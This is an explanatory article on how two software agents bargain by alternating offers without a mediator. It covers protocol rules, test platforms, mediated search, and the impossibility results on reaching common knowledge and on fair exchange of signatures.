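# Alternating-offers bargaining between two software agents without a mediator

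## How two agents bargain by taking turns

In alternating-offers bargaining, two parties with opposed interests try to reach a deal by taking turns. One party makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer, or leaves. They continue until one of them accepts or leaves, or time runs out. People haggle over houses and used cars in roughly this way. Economists have analysed the procedure as a formal game since the 1970s, and computer scientists adopted it from the 1990s for software agents, which are programs that act on behalf of an owner. The procedure needs no mediator, a third party that takes information from both sides and proposes, selects or enforces a deal.

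### The terms of a simple sale

Suppose one agent is selling a used laptop and another wants to buy it. The seller's owner will take no less than 60, and the buyer's owner will pay no more than 100. Neither agent knows the other's limit. To compare possible deals, each agent needs a utility, a number that is higher for deals its owner prefers. In a sale, this can usually be an amount of money. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a study in which language models haggle in a simulated market, defines the buyer's utility as its limit minus the price, and the seller's as the price minus its limit. At a price of 84, the laptop's buyer gains 16 and the seller 24.

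These limits are called reservation values. An agent's reservation value is the worst terms it should accept rather than make no deal, and it normally depends on what its owner can get elsewhere. If a nearby shop sells the same laptop for 100, the buyer has no reason to pay more than 100 here; the shop is its outside option. The gap between the buyer's limit of 100 and the seller's limit of 60 is the surplus, the total gain from a deal. Any price between the limits divides this 40 without changing the total. If the seller's limit were 100 and the buyer's were 60, there would be no surplus, and the agents could do no better than to find this out quickly and end the negotiation.

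A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal would be better for one side without being worse for the other. When the laptop sale involves only price, every price from 60 to 100 is Pareto-efficient, because whatever one side gains from a different price the other loses. The concept is of little use until the agents bargain over more than price. Suppose the seller also offers fast delivery, which costs it 4 and is worth 10 to the buyer. A price of 80 with slow delivery leaves each side a gain of 20, while a price of 87 with fast delivery leaves each side a gain of 23, so the deal at 80 is not Pareto-efficient. Both agents might well accept it anyway, because neither knows what fast delivery is worth to the other.

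When money is not a convenient measure, designers often score deals on a scale from 0 to 1. *Using the Genius Framework for Running Autonomous Negotiating Parties* (Baarslag, Pasman and colleagues, 2019) describes how this score, called utility, is calculated in Genius, a widely used test platform for negotiating agents. Each issue has a weight, and the weights sum to 1. Each possible value of an issue has a score. To find the utility of a deal, the agent divides the score of each value in the deal by the highest score for that issue, multiplies by the issue's weight, and adds up the results. If brand has a weight of 0.5, and the owner gives Apple the highest score of 0.7 and Dell 0.4, then Apple adds 0.5 to the utility of a deal and Dell adds about 0.29.

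The reservation value becomes a threshold on the same scale. According to Baarslag and colleagues, agents in Genius that fail to agree normally receive 0, whatever their reservation value. Yet the researchers also describe leaving early as a way for an agent to fall back on its reservation value. An agent with a reservation value of 0.3 should refuse an offer worth 0.2 if leaving gives it 0.3, but accept if leaving gives it nothing. Anyone interpreting scores from such a platform has to know which payoff applied.

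*Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (Sánchez-Anguix, Valero and colleagues, 2016) separates the protocol of a negotiation from the agents' strategies. The protocol is the set of rules for when each agent may send a message and what kinds of message it may send. A strategy is an agent's private method for choosing among the moves the rules allow, including which offers to accept, which to make, how fast to concede and when to give up. *Automating Negotiation for M-Services* (Paurobally, Turner and Jennings, 2003) makes the same division for agents that bargain over services on mobile phones, and combines a single public protocol with three private strategies.

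The rules can ensure that the agents take turns and, with a deadline, that the process stops, but they cannot ensure that the agents find a deal whenever there is a surplus, let alone a fair or efficient one. Any experimental result for the protocol therefore also depends on the strategies the agents used.

### The protocol as a state machine

Alternating-offers bargaining can be described by a small state machine, which lists the situations a process can be in and the moves that lead from one to another. Each round consists of one turn by the agent called the initiator, followed by one turn in which the other agent, the responder, answers. In most software, a host platform or simulator carries the messages and enforces turns and deadlines but proposes no deals.

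| State | Who may move | Legal messages, and where each leads |
|---|---|---|
| No offer yet | Initiator | Offer: responder's turn. Exit: no deal. |
| Initiator's offer is open | Responder | Accept: deal. Offer: initiator's turn. Exit: no deal. |
| Responder's offer is open | Initiator | Accept: deal. Offer: responder's turn. Exit: no deal. |
| Deal | Nobody | The process is over, and the last offer is the outcome. |
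| No deal | Nobody | The process is over, and each side has its outside option. |

If there is a deadline and it passes, the process moves from its current state to the no-deal state. The initiator cannot accept on its first turn because there is no offer yet. The machine doesn't need a separate rejection message because an agent rejects the current offer by making a counteroffer.

*Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) writes these rules as functions. Let Bid be the set of all possible offers. The legal moves are Bid ∪ {end} on the opening turn and Bid ∪ {accept, end} on every later turn, and there are none once the talks have stopped. After each turn, the talks continue only if the deadline has not passed, no agent has ended them, and the agents have not reached an agreement. When the talks stop, the outcome is the agreed offer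 if there is one, and a failure otherwise. On a strict reading, an acceptance therefore still counts if the deadline passes during the turn in which the agent accepts.

Paurobally and colleagues drew up a richer state machine, in which either agent may open the talks and the messages differ in how far they commit the sender. An agent that receives a "proposal" may agree, reject it, or go back to making requests, but an "offer" is take-it-or-leave-it, so the agent that receives one may only agree or reject. A rejection or a timeout can end the talks from any open state. Such refinements give agents more ways to work towards a deal, but they also give the designer more cases to program.

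After the opening turn, the roles of initiator and responder are nearly symmetric, because each agent answers the other's latest offer. The roles differ again at the end. If the deadline is a fixed number of full rounds, the responder has the last turn, and a counteroffer on that turn is useless because the initiator has no turn left to accept it. The initiator's last offer is therefore, in effect, a take-it-or-leave-it offer. For example, the programmed counterpart in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for language-model negotiators, can accept or refuse in the last round but cannot make a counteroffer.

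### Two runs of the laptop sale

Take the seller as initiator and the buyer as responder, with limits of 60 and 100 as before, and allow one offer per turn.

In round 1 the seller asks 105, which is above the buyer's limit, so the buyer cannot accept and offers 65. The seller could accept 65 for a gain of 5, but opens round 2 by asking 92. The buyer could accept 92 for a gain of 8, but offers 74. In round 3 the seller asks 84 and the buyer accepts. The process stops in the deal state after five offers and one acceptance, with a gain of 24 for the seller and 16 for the buyer.

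The rules don't explain why the buyer refused 92 and accepted 84. Refusing 92 put a certain gain of 8 at risk, because the seller could have left, but it led to a gain of 16. A buyer with a different strategy would have accepted 92, and a greedier one might have held out for 78 and either got it or ended up with no deal.

The second run is the same except that the seller concedes very slowly. In round 1 the seller asks 105 and the buyer offers 65, as before. In round 2 the seller asks 103 and the buyer offers 67. In round 3 the seller asks 102, and the buyer exits. Neither side gains anything, and a surplus of 40 is lost. Any price strictly between 60 and 100 would have been better for both.

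The buyer's decision to leave is plainly a mistake to an observer who knows both limits, but it may have been reasonable given what the buyer knew. The seller had named three asking prices, all above the buyer's limit, and had come down by 3 in total. A seller with a true limit of 101 could have sent the same messages, and the buyer would be right to leave that seller. The actual seller perhaps made the bigger mistake, because it rejected offers of 65 and 67, both above its own limit, and can't accept either now that the buyer has left.

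### Several offers in one turn

Guoming Lai, Katia Sycara and Cuihong Li described a version of the protocol for deals with many issues, in an early form in *A Decentralized Model for Multi-attribute Negotiations* (Sycara, Lai and Li, 2006) and more fully in *A Decentralized Model for Automated Multi-attribute Negotiations with Incomplete Information* (Lai, Sycara and Li, 2008). The proposing agent may make a limited number of offers at once, and the other may pick the best of them. If it rejects them all, the two exchange roles. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues call this the k-alternating protocol, where k is the largest number of offers allowed per turn. The initiator begins a round by accepting one of the offers it received in the previous round, leaving, or sending up to k offers. The responder then has the same three choices for the offers it has just received. When k = 1, this is the ordinary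 protocol.

In their worked example, k = 3, agent A is the initiator and agent B is the responder. In the first round, A sends three offers. B finds none of them acceptable and sends three of its own. A finds none of these acceptable either and opens the second round with only two new offers, since k is only the maximum number of offers per turn. B accepts one of them, labelled A4, which ends the negotiation after two rounds and eight offers. If A had sent its offers one at a time in the same order, A4 would not have reached B until the fourth round.

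The laptop sale shows why a bundle can help. Suppose the seller is aiming for a gain of 23. A price of 83 with slow delivery and a price of 87 with fast delivery are equally good for the seller, so it sends both. The buyer would gain 17 from the slow option and 23 from the fast one. If the buyer accepts the fast option, the agents reach the more efficient deal without either disclosing its costs or values. Lai and colleagues' agents generalize this idea. Each agent considers offers that are equally good for itself, picks the one closest to the best offer its opponent made last time, and adds several others near it.

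When price is the only issue, however, a bundle of offers is pointless, because a buyer that receives asks of 84, 87 and 90 will consider only the 84.

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues also argue that making more offers per turn raises the chance that one will suit the other side, reveals more about the sender's preferences, and may lead to agreement in fewer messages, which matters on devices with little bandwidth. They consider the protocol suitable for agents with about equal power, for instance where neither has a monopoly over a resource. These arguments are reasons to expect an advantage, not measurements of one. An opponent that learns the sender's preferences can also use them to bargain harder, as well as to find a better deal for both.

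The counts of rounds in these papers are not directly comparable. Lai and colleagues count periods, in which one agent proposes, while Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues count rounds, in which each agent takes a turn, so ten periods equal five rounds.

### Rules that a designer must fix

The state machine leaves several questions open, and two systems that both claim to use alternating offers may answer them differently.

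Going first may give an agent an advantage. Festen (2018), in *Evaluating Multiparty Multilateral Turn-Taking Negotiation Protocols*, argues that the agent that opens has more initiative and can steer the talks, while the agent that moves last has more information. Festen regards both biases as unwanted but accepts them in exchange for a simple protocol. Choosing the opening agent at random is fair on average, though not in any single negotiation. *TERMS-Bench* balances the two orders across its test conditions so that going first does not bias the comparison between models. The agent that takes the first turn is not always the first to name a price. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, the buyer takes the first turn after the seller has posted a listing price.

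An agent usually cannot go back and accept an offer that it earlier refused. Under the 2026 rules of the Automated Negotiation League (ANL), a contest between negotiating agents, a counteroffer rejects and overrides the offer before it. The k-alternating protocol likewise lets an agent accept only from the latest batch. An agent that refuses an offer may still get the same terms later, but it is no longer certain to. For example, a buyer that turned down 92 can still offer 92 later, but the seller must then agree to it.

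An offer may carry an expiry time. *LLM-X* (2026), a messaging system for personal language-model agents, puts each offer into a structured message with fields for the terms, the conditions of acceptance and the period during which the offer is valid. Some designs also let the sender withdraw an offer. *A Digital Marketplace Combining WS-Agreement, Service Negotiation Protocols and Heterogeneous Services* (Vigne, Mangler and Schikuta, 2023) lists a "withdraw" message among the building blocks of an earlier specification for bargaining over web services, and "expired" among that specification's message types.

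Acceptance can end the agents' bargaining without binding anyone to the deal. According to *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* (2025), one of the two protocols that dominate research on cloud service contracts has a state called "acceptable", which means that a party is willing to take an offer as it stands but has not committed to it. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues imagine a trade fair where agents on visitors' phones bargain with stallholders' agents. Any deal the agents reach is only a recommendation to their owners, who may renegotiate it in person.

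A designer must also decide how many issues each offer must cover. Festen requires every offer to give a value for every issue, so agents can't settle one issue and leave the others for later, as people often do. This makes offers easier to compare and agents easier to build. It also lets an agent accept at any time and be sure that nothing remains to discuss.

Banning repeated offers forces the talks to end if the set of possible deals is finite. If prices are whole numbers from 1 to 200, for example, there can be at most 200 offers. But the ban also prevents an agent from standing firm, because a seller that wants to hold at 84 would have to name another price on its next turn. NegMAS, an open-source library for simulated negotiation, has a milder rule, off by default, that only bars an agent from rejecting a deal and then proposing the same deal back.

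A deadline can be set in rounds or in clock time. Baarslag and colleagues point out that a slow agent makes fewer offers under a time limit, while under a round limit, computing time doesn't count against the deadline. A round limit therefore suits comparisons of bargaining skill, and a time limit suits comparisons of complete systems. The Automated Negotiation League's 2026 rules set a known number of rounds, while Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2020) gave their agents 60 seconds in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*. The supply-chain league of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition sets both a round limit and a time limit, and counts a negotiation without agreement by the deadline as a failure.

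When a host limits both the time and the number of rounds, an agent may not have access to both limits. NegMAS ends a session at whichever limit comes first. It prints a warning when an agent written for Genius joins such a session, because that agent can access only the time limit. The agent may plan its concessions around that limit, but the session may run out of rounds first.

Only some protocols let an agent leave the talks. Aydoğan and colleagues describe one in which an agent can leave on any turn, including the first. In their second protocol, all agents make offers and then vote on each one, and they must stay until they reach agreement or the deadline. Without an exit or a deadline, two stubborn agents could exchange offers forever, an outcome known as impasse. The exact point at which an agent may leave can also change the division that theory predicts.

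Festen discusses a protocol by Dave de Jonge and Carles Sierra in which any agent may propose at any time, and asks how an agent could tell whether a silent partner is waiting or has left. Strict turns remove part of this problem, because only one agent is free to act at any moment. But that agent may be slow, may have crashed, or may have sent a message that never arrived, and the other cannot tell these apart without a rule.

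In NegMAS, a session ends as timed out if an agent overruns the time for its turn. If an agent rejects an offer without proposing another, the session ends by default as though the agent had left. An agent can send a message asking for more time, by default almost without limit. According to the documentation, an explicit "no response" message ends the negotiation, but in the code it only skips the agent's turn. An experimenter who relied on the documentation would therefore misread what happened in sessions where an agent sent this message.

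In Genius, when an agent crashes or makes an illegal move in a two-party negotiation, the session ends, the offender receives its reservation value, and its opponent receives the utility of the last offer. This penalty discourages faulty agents, but it also means that a score in the results does not always correspond to a deal. Paurobally and colleagues instead let the two agents respond to a timeout by opening a new negotiation over whether to restart the old one.

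### Origins, and the stacked protocol

The Swedish economist Ingolf Ståhl analysed a finite version of the game in *Bargaining Theory* (1972). Two players take turns making proposals, and the game ends after a known number of periods. One can therefore solve it by working out what the players would accept in the last period and reasoning backwards. Ariel Rubinstein, in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), removed the limit on the number of periods. The players take turns proposing how to divide a fixed sum, and the game moves to the next period whenever a proposal is rejected. They have a reason to agree because delay leaves them worse off. One version represents this loss with a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after one period. Rubinstein showed that with discounting there is exactly one outcome that rational players would reach.

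Rubinstein's basic game lacks two of the rules in the table above, the deadline and the option to exit. Bargaining between software agents includes both because a program with a finite battery or an impatient owner cannot bargain for ever, and an agent with other sellers to try should be able to leave.

Agent researchers adopted the turn-taking from Rubinstein's model but left out much of the rest. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) credits the structure of its protocol to a 1998 paper by Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings, which gave agents formulas for choosing the next offer from the deadline and the opponent's behaviour, whereas Rubinstein's players compute an equilibrium. The rules also spread to neighbouring fields. Vigne and colleagues report a proposal to use Rubinstein's alternating offers for two-party bargaining over computing services, and the survey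 of cloud contracts names Rubinstein's protocol as one of the two that dominate that field. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes alternating offers as standard for two parties.

Current test platforms mostly run a generalization of this protocol called the stacked alternating-offers protocol, which Aydoğan and colleagues designed for three or more agents. The agents take turns in a fixed order. On its turn, each agent may accept the most recent offer, replace it with another, or end the talks for everyone. An offer becomes a deal once all the other agents have accepted it in succession. In their example, agent 1 makes an offer, agent 2 replaces it, agents 3 and 1 accept, and agent 2's offer becomes the deal.

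With n agents, a deal requires one offer followed by n − 1 acceptances in a row. With two agents, a single acceptance is enough and a fixed turn order means they alternate, so the stacked protocol reduces to plain alternating offers. NegMAS also needs only one acceptance in reply, because by default it counts an offer as its sender's own acceptance and declares a deal when the number of acceptances equals the number of agents. Baarslag and colleagues describe Genius's separate program for two-party talks as basically a hard-coded version of the stacked protocol, and Renting and colleagues used the stacked protocol itself in tests that only ever had two parties. The league that ANAC (2026) runs between programs and people also alternates turns, even though the two sides can exchange remarks as well as offers.

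Results from two-agent sessions on these platforms therefore apply to the alternating-offers protocol, provided that one checks the settings. The unit of time is the most likely source of error. In NegMAS's *Tutorial run a negotiation*, a session is limited to 20 steps, each a full round in which both agents act. NegMAS can also count each agent's action as a step, in which case the same limit allows only ten rounds.

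## Why agents in open systems do without a mediator

Two agents can bargain by alternating offers without a mediator, but they might do better with one. A third party can do four jobs in a negotiation, some of which are much easier than others for the agents to do themselves.

### Four jobs for a third party

A third party's simplest job is to carry messages and keep them in order, so that both agents agree on which offer is the latest. It can also hold the agents to the rules, for instance by refusing an offer made out of turn. It can search for good deals using information from both sides. Finally, it can make sure that the seller delivers and the buyer pays.

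A host can carry messages and enforce the rules without knowing what any deal is worth to either side. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* proposes a fairly strict host, a program that checks each message between two language-model agents against the protocol's rules before delivering it. The program may also repair a faulty message, but if a repair changed the terms of an offer, the program would be close to a mediator.

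A mediator searches for terms and enforces them, but agents can work out the terms themselves and use a third party only for enforcement. In the simulated marketplace of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), two agents can negotiate a contract over a private channel and sign it. The simulator then enforces delivery, and an agent that breaks the contract pays its victim a penalty of twice the value of one traded unit. Agents can also hand a trade to a neutral party, which can carry it out on the terms they proposed. Once both agents have handed it over, neither can back out.

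### How a mediator searches for a deal

The search job matters most when a contract has many clauses and the value of one depends on another, as the value of a couch may depend on whether it matches the chair. Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, simulated two agents bargaining over 100 clauses, each of which the contract could include or leave out. That allows about 10³⁰ contracts. Each agent had its own random table of gains and losses, between −1 and +1, for every pair of clauses, and its utility was the sum of the entries for the pairs in the contract. The mediator knew neither table. It worked as follows:

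1. The mediator draws up a contract at random and sends it to both agents.
2. Each agent votes to accept or reject it.
3. If both accept, the mediator adds or removes one clause at random and sends out the new version. If either rejects, the mediator returns to the last contract that both accepted and changes one clause of that instead.
4. The mediator stops after a fixed number of proposals.

Klein and colleagues first tried "hill-climbers", agents that accepted a change to the contract only if it made them better off. These agents reached only 86% of the highest possible total utility. They got stuck at contracts where every small change hurt one of them, even though a very different contract would have been better for both.

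Agents that sometimes accept a worse contract can escape such traps. These agents, called "annealers", accepted a loss of ΔU with probability e^(−ΔU/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the negotiation. An annealer has a 61% chance of accepting a loss of 1 at a temperature of 2, but less than 1% at 0.2. Two annealers reached 98% of the highest total utility, but an annealer did badly against a hill-climber. The table gives each agent's utility as a share of the most it could get, with agent 1 first.

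| | Agent 2 hill-climbs | Agent 2 anneals |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 hill-climbs | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.99 / 0.51 |
| Agent 1 anneals | 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.84 |

The two agents face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by hill-climbing, whatever the other does, so if both are self-interested they end up with about 0.73 each when they could have had 0.84.

Klein and colleagues solved this problem by moving the flexibility from the agents to the mediator. The agents could keep rejecting every contract that made them worse off, while the mediator sometimes pursued contracts they had rejected. Each vote was also marked as strong or weak, and a strong acceptance by one agent could override a weak rejection by the other. Total utility rose to about 99% of the maximum, although each agent gave the mediator only two bits of information per proposal.

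An agent could now gain by calling all its votes strong. An exaggerator got 0.93 against a truthful agent's 0.66. The researchers therefore made the mediator count how often it overruled each agent in the other's favour and keep the two counts within three of each other. With this limit, truthful agents did better than exaggerators, and the total for two truthful agents fell only slightly.

Two agents taking turns could not easily copy this design, because it relies on someone neutral to count the votes. But every run had a mediator, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse the agents would have done without one. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) goes further, claiming that for complex deals with many issues a mediator is "almost always needed" to find joint gains. Simulations that compare mediated and direct bargaining give more direct evidence on that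 claim. The mediated design has remained in use. *Nonlinear Negotiation Approaches for Complex-Network Optimization* (2019) applied it to Wi-Fi, where the contract assigns a channel to every access point.

### The trade fair and the shopping mall

An open system is one that agents with different owners and designers can join or leave at any time. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues argue that it may be hard to find a mediator that every agent in such a system would trust. They do not claim that direct bargaining finds better deals, and they note that most earlier work on complex preferences used a mediator and that most of the exceptions handled only special cases.

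The main example is a trade fair. Each stallholder installs an agent on a computer at the stand, and each visitor downloads one to a phone. The owners tell their agents what they want, for instance by filling in a questionnaire. As a visitor walks around, the phone comes within Bluetooth range of a few stands at a time, and the agents at those stands can start bargaining with the visitor's agent. If two agents find a deal that is good enough for both and among the best the visitor can get nearby, they notify their owners. The visitor may then walk over to the stand.

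The example shows why an agent needs to bargain with many strangers at short notice, but it is less convincing as a case against mediators. The fair's organisers already set the rules and message formats that every agent must follow, and they could presumably run a mediator too. The example also needs no enforcement, because the agents' deals do not bind their owners.

A shopping mall, which Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues mention more briefly, fits their argument better. Many shops compete for the same customers, and it is unclear who should mediate. A shop would be unlikely to trust a mediator run by its rival, and shoppers might distrust one run by the mall's owner, whose income comes from the shops.

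### Privacy, cost and a single point of failure

A mediator that searches for deals has to learn something about both sides. If the agents in the laptop sale told it their limits, it would know that the seller would take 60 and the buyer would pay 100, and each limit would be valuable to the other agent. Klein's mediator receives only votes, but after several hundred proposals it could infer a lot about each agent's preferences.

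*From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) works through a business case in which such secrecy matters. An airline's agent needs rooms for stranded passengers, and no single hotel can take them all. The agent bargains with three hotels at once, and none of them may see the others' terms. Eberhardt and Habiba had hoped that a shared record of the talks would help everyone involved, but applying the confidentiality rules reduced it to three two-party channels. Each hotel could see only its own exchange with the airline, and only the airline could see all three deals. This is a design exercise about one case, so it doesn't show how common such constraints are.

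Direct bargaining leaks information too. The airline's counteroffer to one hotel depends on what the others have offered, so a hotel can learn something about its rivals from the price alone. Eberhardt and Habiba's design can control the release of fixed facts, such as a delivery date, but not what an opponent infers from a series of counteroffers. Without a mediator, fewer parties learn an agent's secrets, but the opponent is still one of them.

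Scalability and reliability also favour direct bargaining. In *Fair Exchange*, a survey of protocols for swapping digital items, Torabi Dashti and Mauw point out that a third party that handles every exchange scales poorly. It can become a bottleneck and gives attackers a single target. A host has some of the same drawbacks, since the agents on it can't bargain while it is down. However, an attacker who breaks into a host finds the offers agents have made but not their limits.

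### One platform for everyone

The argument from open systems depends on the assumption that each pair of agents has to find its own mediator. This would be impractical for 1,000 agents, which form 499,500 possible pairs. But if all the agents trusted the same platform, they would need only 1,000 relationships, one between each agent and the platform. Agents could still come and go, and two strangers would have a mediator as soon as they met.

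Online shopping already works somewhat like this. According to Torabi Dashti and Mauw, people buy from unfamiliar websites largely because they trust credit card companies, which keep records and compensate fraud victims. The buyer and the shop do not need to trust each other or find someone they both know.

This is a strong objection, but it applies to some of a mediator's jobs more than others. To enforce payment, a card company needs to know who is paying whom and how much, but not the most that the buyer would have paid. A buyer may reasonably trust the company to handle a refund but not to know the buyer's limit, especially if the company takes a percentage of the price and so earns more when the price is higher. Two agents that use different platforms also still face the original problem. When limits are private, even a completely trustworthy mediator cannot always bring about every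 deal that would benefit both sides.

Some designs fall between a mediating platform and none at all. The marketplace of Vigne and colleagues stores instructions for dealing with many different services. A customer's software downloads these instructions and runs them itself, so the marketplace helps strangers understand each other's messages without taking part in the talks.

The case for doing without a mediator is therefore fairly good for searching for deals and much weaker for enforcing them. Agents that bargain directly may still have good reason to use a large platform for payment. The limits on what two agents can achieve alone also apply to the end of the negotiation rather than to the haggling.

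### Why neither agent can be certain of the deal

Suppose the buyer accepts the laptop at 84, but the message may get lost. If the buyer hears nothing back, it doesn't know whether it has a deal. The seller can send a confirmation, but then it doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. The buyer can confirm the confirmation, and so on.

Computer scientists know this as the two generals problem, which Jim Gray described in 1978. Two generals must attack a hill together, since either would be destroyed attacking alone, and they can communicate only through messengers who may get lost. To attack safely, they need common knowledge of the plan, which means that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, proved that the generals can never reach common knowledge, however many messengers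 get through.

The proof assumes that the channel could permanently stop delivering messages at any point. It also assumes that an agent that has received nothing for a while must consider it possible that the other has received nothing in that time either.

Two agents cannot make a deal common knowledge by exchanging messages that might get lost. The sender of the last message to arrive hears nothing afterwards, so it cannot tell whether the message arrived. If the deal were common knowledge, the sender would have to know that it was, so the deal would have to be common knowledge even if that message had been lost. The same argument applies to each earlier message in turn. The deal would then have been common knowledge before the agents had communicated at all, which is impossible.

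Each confirmation adds a level of knowledge. After the first, the buyer knows that the seller knows about the acceptance. Halpern and Moses show that no number of such levels is enough for generals who must be certain they will attack at the same time.

Most sales don't require both agents to act at the same time. The seller can ship the laptop on Tuesday and the buyer can pay on Wednesday. Halpern and Moses show that on a channel that may stop working permanently, the agents cannot guarantee that if one acts, the other eventually will too. But they can make it very likely. If each message has an independent 1% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing all three copies of an acceptance is one in a million. Torabi Dashti and Mauw explain that if the channel loses messages but never fails permanently, the agents can number their messages and resend them until they get through.

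A period of uncertainty remains, during which the buyer may have to keep its money set aside for a deal it doesn't have. A deadline provides only limited help. Halpern and Moses note that agents with a shared clock can have common knowledge that it is five o'clock. So if both agents knew the deadline from the start, they can have common knowledge that time is up, but not that an acceptance arrived in time.

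Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) shows how a small risk of losing messages could discourage agents from acting at all. Two players each choose whether to act. They gain from acting together only if conditions are right, which is less likely than not, and a player who acts alone loses more than either would gain from acting together. Only player 1 learns whether conditions are right. If they are, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, and each computer then confirms every message it receives until one gets lost.

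If player 2 receives no message, the conditions are probably wrong, so it does nothing. If player 1's computer has sent a message and received no confirmation, either the message or the confirmation got lost. The message is more likely to have been lost, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. Player 2 is therefore probably doing nothing, so player 1 should do nothing too. The same reasoning applies after every further message. As long as player 1 does nothing under the wrong conditions, in the only equilibrium neither player ever acts, even after 50 confirmations.

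Rubinstein thought this result paradoxical. It depends on players who carry the reasoning through every step, and on how they learn about the conditions. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* describes a variation in which a mediator tells both players about the conditions in the same way. They can then act together, provided that messages fail rarely enough. Suppose that acting together gains 10, acting alone loses 30, doing nothing gains 0, and the mediator's two messages fail independently. A player that has received its message, and expects the other to act on receiving one, should act as long as the chance of failure is below 25%. A mediator can therefore help just by telling both sides the same thing, without searching for a deal or enforcing one.

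### Why neither agent wants to sign first

A message may also fail to arrive because its sender chose not to send it. Suppose the agents have agreed on 84 and must now exchange signatures on a contract. If the seller signs first, the buyer can keep the signed contract without signing it, and use it as a guaranteed price while looking for a better one. An exchange is fair if each side gets the other's item or neither does. A trusted third party makes this easy by collecting both items and then passing them on, as Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner describe.

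Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi argued in 1980 that two parties cannot guarantee a fair exchange of signatures without a third party. Torabi Dashti and Mauw explain the argument by supposing that two agents take turns sending messages until each can work out the other's signature. Only the recipient learns anything from a message, so one agent will be able to work out the other's signature first. That agent can then stop and keep the signature without giving its own.

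The argument holds even if every message arrives on time, as long as one party may cheat and neither has a reason to trust the other. It also depends on how a party obtains a signature. Even, Goldreich and Lempel (1985) state the condition in *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts*. The recipient must be unable to compute even a single bit of the signature before one particular message, and able to compute the whole signature after it.

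Torabi Dashti and Mauw report that Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner showed in 1999 that fair exchange is also impossible between two honest agents that may crash, if there is no limit on how long a message may take. They showed that a method for fair exchange would also provide a method for reaching consensus under these conditions, which earlier work had proved impossible. Here too, a waiting agent cannot tell a crashed partner from a slow one. It may wait for ever, or give up after its partner has already completed its side of the exchange.

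A time limit on messages removes that difficulty, but participants can still cheat. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) assumed that messages arrive on schedule and that participants may be malicious. They proved that fair exchange still has no solution without an identified participant that all the others can trust in advance.

These results rule out guarantees, but people often manage without them. In an example from Torabi Dashti and Mauw, a passenger tears a 100-euro note in two and gives the taxi driver one half, promising the other on arrival. The driver has a reason to complete the trip, and the passenger gains nothing by keeping the second half. This works if both are rational, but a spiteful passenger could still keep the second half.

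Another of their examples is close to alternating offers. The owner of a property signs a letter declaring that the buyer will own the property and owe the price as soon as the buyer signs too. Neither can end up with both the property and the money. However, the buyer can sign whenever it likes, and until then the owner can't safely sell to anyone else. The example also assumes an authority, such as a city hall, that will recognise the letter and transfer the property.

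### Partial substitutes for a trusted party

An expiry date would release the owner in that example only if the owner could prove when the buyer signed. A digital signature shows who signed and what they signed, but not when. The design by Eberhardt and Habiba therefore lets the seller decide, by its own clock, whether the deadline has passed. Every revised offer is a new record, and an acceptance must contain an identifier computed from the exact version it accepts, so the buyer cannot accept one version and later claim to have accepted another. The seller then either confirms the deal or closes the offer, and cannot do both.

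Before accepting an offer, the buyer's system sets aside the most that the deal could cost. For example, if a buyer has a budget of 10,000, has committed 4,000 and has set aside 3,500 for other pending deals, its system must refuse an offer that could cost 3,000. Even after the deadline has passed, the buyer must keep this money set aside until it receives the seller's notice that the offer is closed, because a confirmation may be on its way. Eberhardt and Habiba accept the risk of waiting to avoid a worse one, a confirmed deal that the buyer cannot pay for. The design also cannot stop a seller from signing a false statement or failing to deliver, though the signatures give the buyer evidence to use later. The parts that handle money and stock exist so far only as a specification.

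The protocol by Even and colleagues addresses the problem of signing first by avoiding a single decisive message. Each side holds many pairs of secrets and needs to obtain one complete pair from the other. At the start, each receives one secret from every pair, and the sender cannot tell which one. The two sides then take turns revealing all their secrets one bit at a time. Since each can check the bits against the secrets it already has, the chance of cheating successfully shrinks exponentially with the number of pairs. If one side stops late, the other can find the remaining bits by trial and error in about twice the computing time the side that stopped would need. This assumes similar computing power, which is doubtful when an agent on a phone bargains with a large retailer's agent. The protocol also requires many messages for each contract.

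Calling a third party only in disputes is probably the most practical of these ideas. In the usual version, which Torabi Dashti and Mauw describe, each side sends a commitment to its item and then the item itself, four messages in all. If both follow the protocol, the third party isn't involved. If an item fails to arrive, the side waiting for it sends its messages to the third party, which either cancels the exchange or completes it from the commitments. In the protocol of Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, either side can force a fair ending through the third party without the other's cooperation.

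The agents still need a third party that both can eventually reach. In general, it must also keep a record of disputed exchanges more or less indefinitely, or it might cancel an exchange for one side and complete it for the other. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* (Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues) avoids this record-keeping by using a judge who needs no memory of earlier rulings, but it makes a fair outcome very likely rather than certain. The method also works only if the third party can reproduce or revoke at least one of the items. For example, it can't reproduce a laptop, but it may be able to reverse a payment.

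Agents could instead put the money in escrow with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly). The buyer locks up 84, and the program pays the seller when certain conditions hold. The program can check that a file is the right one, but not that a parcel contains a laptop. If it waits for the buyer to confirm delivery, the buyer can refuse, and if it pays automatically after a week, the seller can send an empty box. The agents would need an arbitrator for such cases.

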